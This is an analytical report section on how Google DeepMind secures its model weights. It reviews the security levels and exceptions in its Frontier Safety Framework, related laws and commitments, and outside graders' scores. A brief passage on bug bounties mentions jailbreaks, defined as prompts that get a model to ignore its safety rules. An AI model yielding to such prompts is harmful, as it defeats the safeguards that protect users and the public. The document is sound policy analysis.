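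Outsiders would see little of this. Google would probably report the CCL in its published safety report on the model, but the framework does not commit it to publishing the security level in place, the date Google reached that level or the results of the penetration tests the framework mentions. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That condition would not apply if Google considered its own protections sufficient.

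Google came fairly close to this situation in November 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older test of hacking skills, where Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. This put it above the alert threshold. In a newer test that simulated complete attacks, it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish, so Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the CCL. It reached none of the other CCLs either, so the framework's recommended security levels did not yet apply to it. This result therefore doesn't show how well Google was protecting its weights.

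The same report shows how much the result of an assessment depends on how the threshold is defined. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Version 3.0 then changed the assessment method to focus on additional real-world harm, and under the new method Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind considers the new method better calibrated, and it may be, but the company has a conflict of interest because it must pay for any extra security that its own assessment finds necessary.

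### Recommendations and exceptions

The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind addresses them to the whole industry. Each is its view of the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" to models with a given capability. Google's commitment for its own models is looser. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, it can treat the security of a model at a CCL as acceptable in any of these cases:

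- The protections reach the recommended level.
- Google otherwise judges them adequate, for example because they match what others apply to similar models.
- Google decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Under the second option, Google could miss its own recommended level and still follow the framework. The provision for a pause also weakened. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind "would" hold back a model or take other steps if protections weren't ready. In version 2.0, a response plan "may" include a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a pause and instead list conditions for further development and deployment. Those conditions could have the same effect as a pause if Google applied them strictly.

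The levels also depend on what other developers do. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 removed that sentence but kept the idea in its exceptions, which allow Google to lower its own recommendation if a public model with weaker security has similar capabilities. Google DeepMind also added that the whole field must adopt SL4 together.

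The argument for this exception is sound. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a careless competitor, strong security at Google prevents less harm, and Google alone bears the burden. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and then the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The exception is also hard to apply honestly, because companies don't publish their security levels and Google would often have to guess what it was matching. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and stressed that nobody states this publicly.

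### Outside requirements

Promises and laws made since 2024 require developers to protect weights, but don't set a level on RAND's scale. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitment on the security of unreleased weights repeats the promise made to the White House in July 2023. The companies also agreed to publish frameworks like Google DeepMind's, and twelve developers had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

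The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must state which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind added these two groups with SL2+, so the code may be one reason for the change.

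California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. This makes the wording of the exceptions more important for Google, because a regulator could enforce a firm promise to reach SL2+ but would struggle to enforce a promise to do whatever the company judges adequate.

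A GovAI researcher, giving a personal view, made a related criticism in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The researcher welcomed SL2+ as a stronger standard as concern about insider threats grows, but called the new governance section thin. Google DeepMind didn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also leaves open when outside experts take part and what information they receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

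### Comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have policies with a similar structure, under which each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and links safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic has been more open about when it raised its security. In May 2025 it announced that it was applying its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The standard was meant to stop most attackers other than well-resourced states and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described some of the measures, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Google DeepMind had the same doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later that year,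 when it still recommended SL2 for such a model.

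## How outside reviewers judged the document and the follow-up

Outside researchers have graded Google DeepMind's safety practices several times since October 2023. The company has usually ranked near the top, though the companies as a group did poorly. Nearly all of these grades depend on what the companies chose to publish, and no reviewer inspected the systems that hold Google's model weights. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that Google described its practices well, and Google may receive a low score only because it published little.

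### Marks for the October 2023 document

The first scores came within days, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The review compared six companies' answers with the 42 practices in the UK government's paper. Fifteen researchers took part, with backgrounds including AI safety, regulation, forecasting and the security of language models. For each practice, a company received 2 points if its policy met it, 1 if it might, and 0 if it did not. At least two people checked every score.

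| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Google DeepMind scored 63 of a possible 84 points (75%), a C on the reviewers' scale. The reviewers thought it had done fairly well across the board, and praised a rule that teams must apply to a dedicated data team before using data for research. It lost points mainly on capability scaling, because it was still preparing its policy for future models. Anthropic was the only company that had already published such a policy.

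The total score is a weak measure of security. The government's eight security practices were worth 16 points, or 19% of the total, so a company could answer that part poorly and still score respectably. Google DeepMind lost 21 points overall, most heavily on scaling, which suggests that the reviewers found its security answer reasonably good.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' written comments discuss security at four other companies but not at Google DeepMind. They called Microsoft's controls excellent but wanted a stronger commitment to protecting weights, such as requiring several people to authorise access. Amazon did well on the physical security of its data centres, OpenAI was slightly behind the others, and Meta, which releases model weights openly, lost many of its points on security. The criticism of Microsoft would fit Google DeepMind at least as well, since its security section does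 not cover who can open the weights.

The reviewers scored how clearly each text matched the government's list, so a company with strong defences and a short answer would have scored badly. The method also could not detect exaggeration. The reviewers described their work as a rapid review and invited criticism.

### Soares and Gray on the same text

Two other readers ranked the policies that week and disagreed about Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. He thought no company's policy was close to adequate, would have given them all an F, and dismissed Google DeepMind's as "low-content corporate platitudes". Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely, rated Google DeepMind's policy far above Microsoft's and wrote that Google DeepMind "takes security seriously".

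Soares and Gray were largely judging different things. Soares wanted to see a company face up to the danger of building AI more capable than people, and the "platitudes" remark applied to the whole document. Gray judged security, such as stopping outsiders from stealing weights, separately from safe deployment, and thought different companies were credible on each. On security, Gray credited Google DeepMind with detailed answers that pointed to work Google had already done. A reader can accept both judgments, since the document has a fair amount of detail about existing defences and much less about what the company would do with a dangerous model.

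Gray also had reservations, finding that many of the answers relied on Google's long experience and a request for trust. In a passage on monitoring the use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, Google DeepMind described using the logs to count benefits to science, although the question was about misuse. But Gray noted that Google DeepMind had explicitly mentioned the danger of a model helping someone build a bioweapon, while Microsoft had not discussed catastrophic risks. This persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind slightly above Microsoft.

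Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much by comparing such documents, because there is little to evaluate unless a company rejects the question or gives an obviously bad answer. If one company offers at most $15,000 for a reported bug and another offers $20,000, it's hard to know what to conclude. Gray thought a meaningful evaluation would have to look at companies' track records and other statements. Soares wanted to go further and have panels of independent actuaries estimate the risk from each developer, because conduct matters more than written answers.

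Outsiders can judge a company's security track record only by the incidents that have become public. When Gray wrote, even Google had not yet discovered Linwei Ding's main theft. Gray also wrote that strong security across Amazon as a whole doesn't show what standards its AI teams follow, and the same caution applies to Google.

### A test of the reporting channel

In February 2024 a researcher, writing in a personal capacity, tested the companies' processes for letting outsiders report security flaws, including flaws in the models themselves. Both the US commitments and the UK policies covered such reporting. The researcher looked up each company's process and submitted test reports.

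Google scored 20 out of 20, matched only by the chipmaker Nvidia. Google DeepMind, which the researcher assessed separately under the UK policies, scored 18, the same as Microsoft. Anthropic scored 13 and OpenAI 12. Companies generally handled reports of ordinary software flaws better than reports about models, and those that used one process for both did better overall.

This test is better evidence than a score for a document because someone used the process, but it covers only a small matter. A company that listed an email address and replied to messages would have earned 17 points. The test did not show how quickly Google fixed anything, and a company can answer messages promptly while protecting its weights poorly.

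Reviewers were less impressed with Google's bug bounty programme. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the Leverhulme reviewers, told the news site Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitment was vague enough that a company could comply with a bounty programme that excluded many problems with models. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Google's programme technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

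Google's bug bounty program still excluded jailbreaks in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers. But the paper also lists model theft as a subject on which Google accepted reports. Accepting those reports matters more for the security of weights than excluding jailbreaks, because a jailbreak doesn't give anyone a copy of the model.

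### One mark out of three for weights

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the closest outside look at weight security in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They assessed 16 companies against the 2023 commitments, divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two authors scored every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team discussed the disagreements.

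Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%, behind only OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80%). On model weights it met one of three:

| Indicator | What a company had to show | Google's mark | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for weights | Controls specifically around the weights; general cybersecurity does not count | No | No information on the security of weights in training Gemini |
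| Insider-threat detection | A programme that relates to its models or AI services | No | No clear sign of such a programme for Gemini |
| Limits on access to weights | Access only for staff whose role requires it; limits on data or code do not count | Yes | Access controls restrict access to necessary personnel |

The first rule put Google at a disadvantage. Google had argued in 2023 that its models were safe because they were on its infrastructure, and Wang and colleagues did not count general security of that kind.

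Google DeepMind had written in October 2023 about a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse, but the scorers probably gave the second "no" because that team covers all of Google. They wanted a programme connected to the company's AI, and the security section doesn't say whether the team watches the people who work on Gemini. A more generous scorer could have reasoned that the team covers Google's infrastructure and therefore the models on it.

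It is also possible that the scorers never considered the passage. Their references include the papers that Meta and Microsoft prepared for the UK summit but not Google DeepMind's. The scorers might have read Google DeepMind's paper and not cited it because they found it too general, but they acknowledged that their collection of sources was incomplete.

Anthropic earned the insider-threat mark because its safety policy indicated that its security standard for models included an insider-risk programme. This evidence was also self-reported, so the difference between the two companies' marks may be due to where each mentioned its programme. The marks do not show which programme would detect theft by an insider.

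Google's one "yes" seems generous. The recorded reason doesn't mention weights, and the source appears to be a general Google paper on how the company protects its production services. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it for their role. The scorers gave Cohere no mark, reasoning that restricting access to infrastructure is not the same as restricting access to weights. Google might have scored zero out of three if they had applied the same reasoning to it.

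Google's one mark out of three for weight security still put it above the average. Wang and colleagues gave that average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results section. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company that received all three marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. With zero for Palantir, the average falls to 17%. Either way, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments.

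A "no" in this study means the authors did not find enough public evidence. They pointed out that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could be keeping its promise in private. They also excluded news reports and other outside sources, so the first Ding indictment could not affect Google's mark for insider-threat detection, even though it was public well before the cut-off date.

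Reviewers' scores for Google's bug bounty varied with their criteria. Google received full marks for its reporting process in February 2024, but Wang and colleagues gave it one of two marks for third-party reporting. Google earned the first mark by extending its existing bounty to AI. It missed the second, which required a bounty set up for models, because its programme was company-wide.

### Secrecy as a defence

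Wang and colleagues noted that at least one company had met each indicator. OpenAI and Microsoft had both described a secure research environment with access controls, and Anthropic had disclosed its insider-risk programme. Other companies could therefore probably reveal more without losing any security. Google could object that explaining how it guards its weights would make them easier to steal, and that a low disclosure score might even be a sign of good security. Wang and colleagues agreed in part, saying that complete openness about the protection of weights could undermine it.

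The reply is incomplete because nobody had shown that a developer can safely disclose the full set. No company met all three indicators, leaving aside Palantir's default marks. Anthropic evidently considered it safe to mention its programme, but it may have been wrong.

For facts as basic as these, though, the authors have the stronger argument. The indicators cover only whether a control exists and whether it applies to the weights, not details that would be far more useful to a thief, such as how large a transfer has to be to set off an alarm or which staff can approve an exception. Google had already revealed that it has an insider-threat team, and it is hard to see how a thief would benefit from learning that the team also covers staff with access to Gemini's weights.

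Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. If companies have good reasons to withhold details, Google's one mark is poor evidence that it protects its weights badly, or that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which each received two marks, protect theirs better. Someone would have to test the companies' protections to compare them, perhaps an auditor who sees the details in confidence and publishes only a conclusion.

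### Grades that leave out the weights

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Google DeepMind got a C overall, behind Anthropic's C+ and just behind OpenAI, which also got a C.

None of the indicators measures the security of model weights. The institute said it could not assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose this information. It instead looked at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still store that model carelessly.

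The index's closest indicator covers how companies treat risks, including "containment", or control over access to models. It belongs to the part of the index that grades published safety frameworks, where Google DeepMind also got a C. The security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework could have influenced that grade, but only as written policy.

The earlier editions have the same gap. Google DeepMind also got a C in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Of the 37 indicators used in 2026, 35 came from that edition, and the two new ones concern safety incidents and military use. The July 2025 edition also had six areas, none of them devoted to information security. Its ranking did not measure Google's security, though a reader could easily take the headline of its press release, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*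 (Hardin, 2025), as a verdict on it.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its panel members share its concerns. A different panel might have judged Google less harshly, but it would have known no more about the weights. The reviews are also not fully independent of each other. Stein-Perlman helped write the Leverhulme review, criticised the first Frontier Safety Framework and runs a tracker of companies' safety research that the institute uses in its index.

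The 2026 edition contains one new statement from Google DeepMind. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind chose the highest option and wrote that the policies, processes and technical safeguards in version 3.1 were "fully implemented and operational". The institute could not verify companies' answers and had to assume they were true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, less than seven weeks after version 3.1 came out. Such quick implementation would make sense if much of the new Security Level 2+ described what Google was already doing.

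Google's answer is also limited to the safeguards "required by the policy and the risks we have detected". Security Level 2+ is tied to certain Critical Capability Levels, so if Google had not found that any of its models had reached one of those levels, it could truthfully have given this answer without having that security in place.
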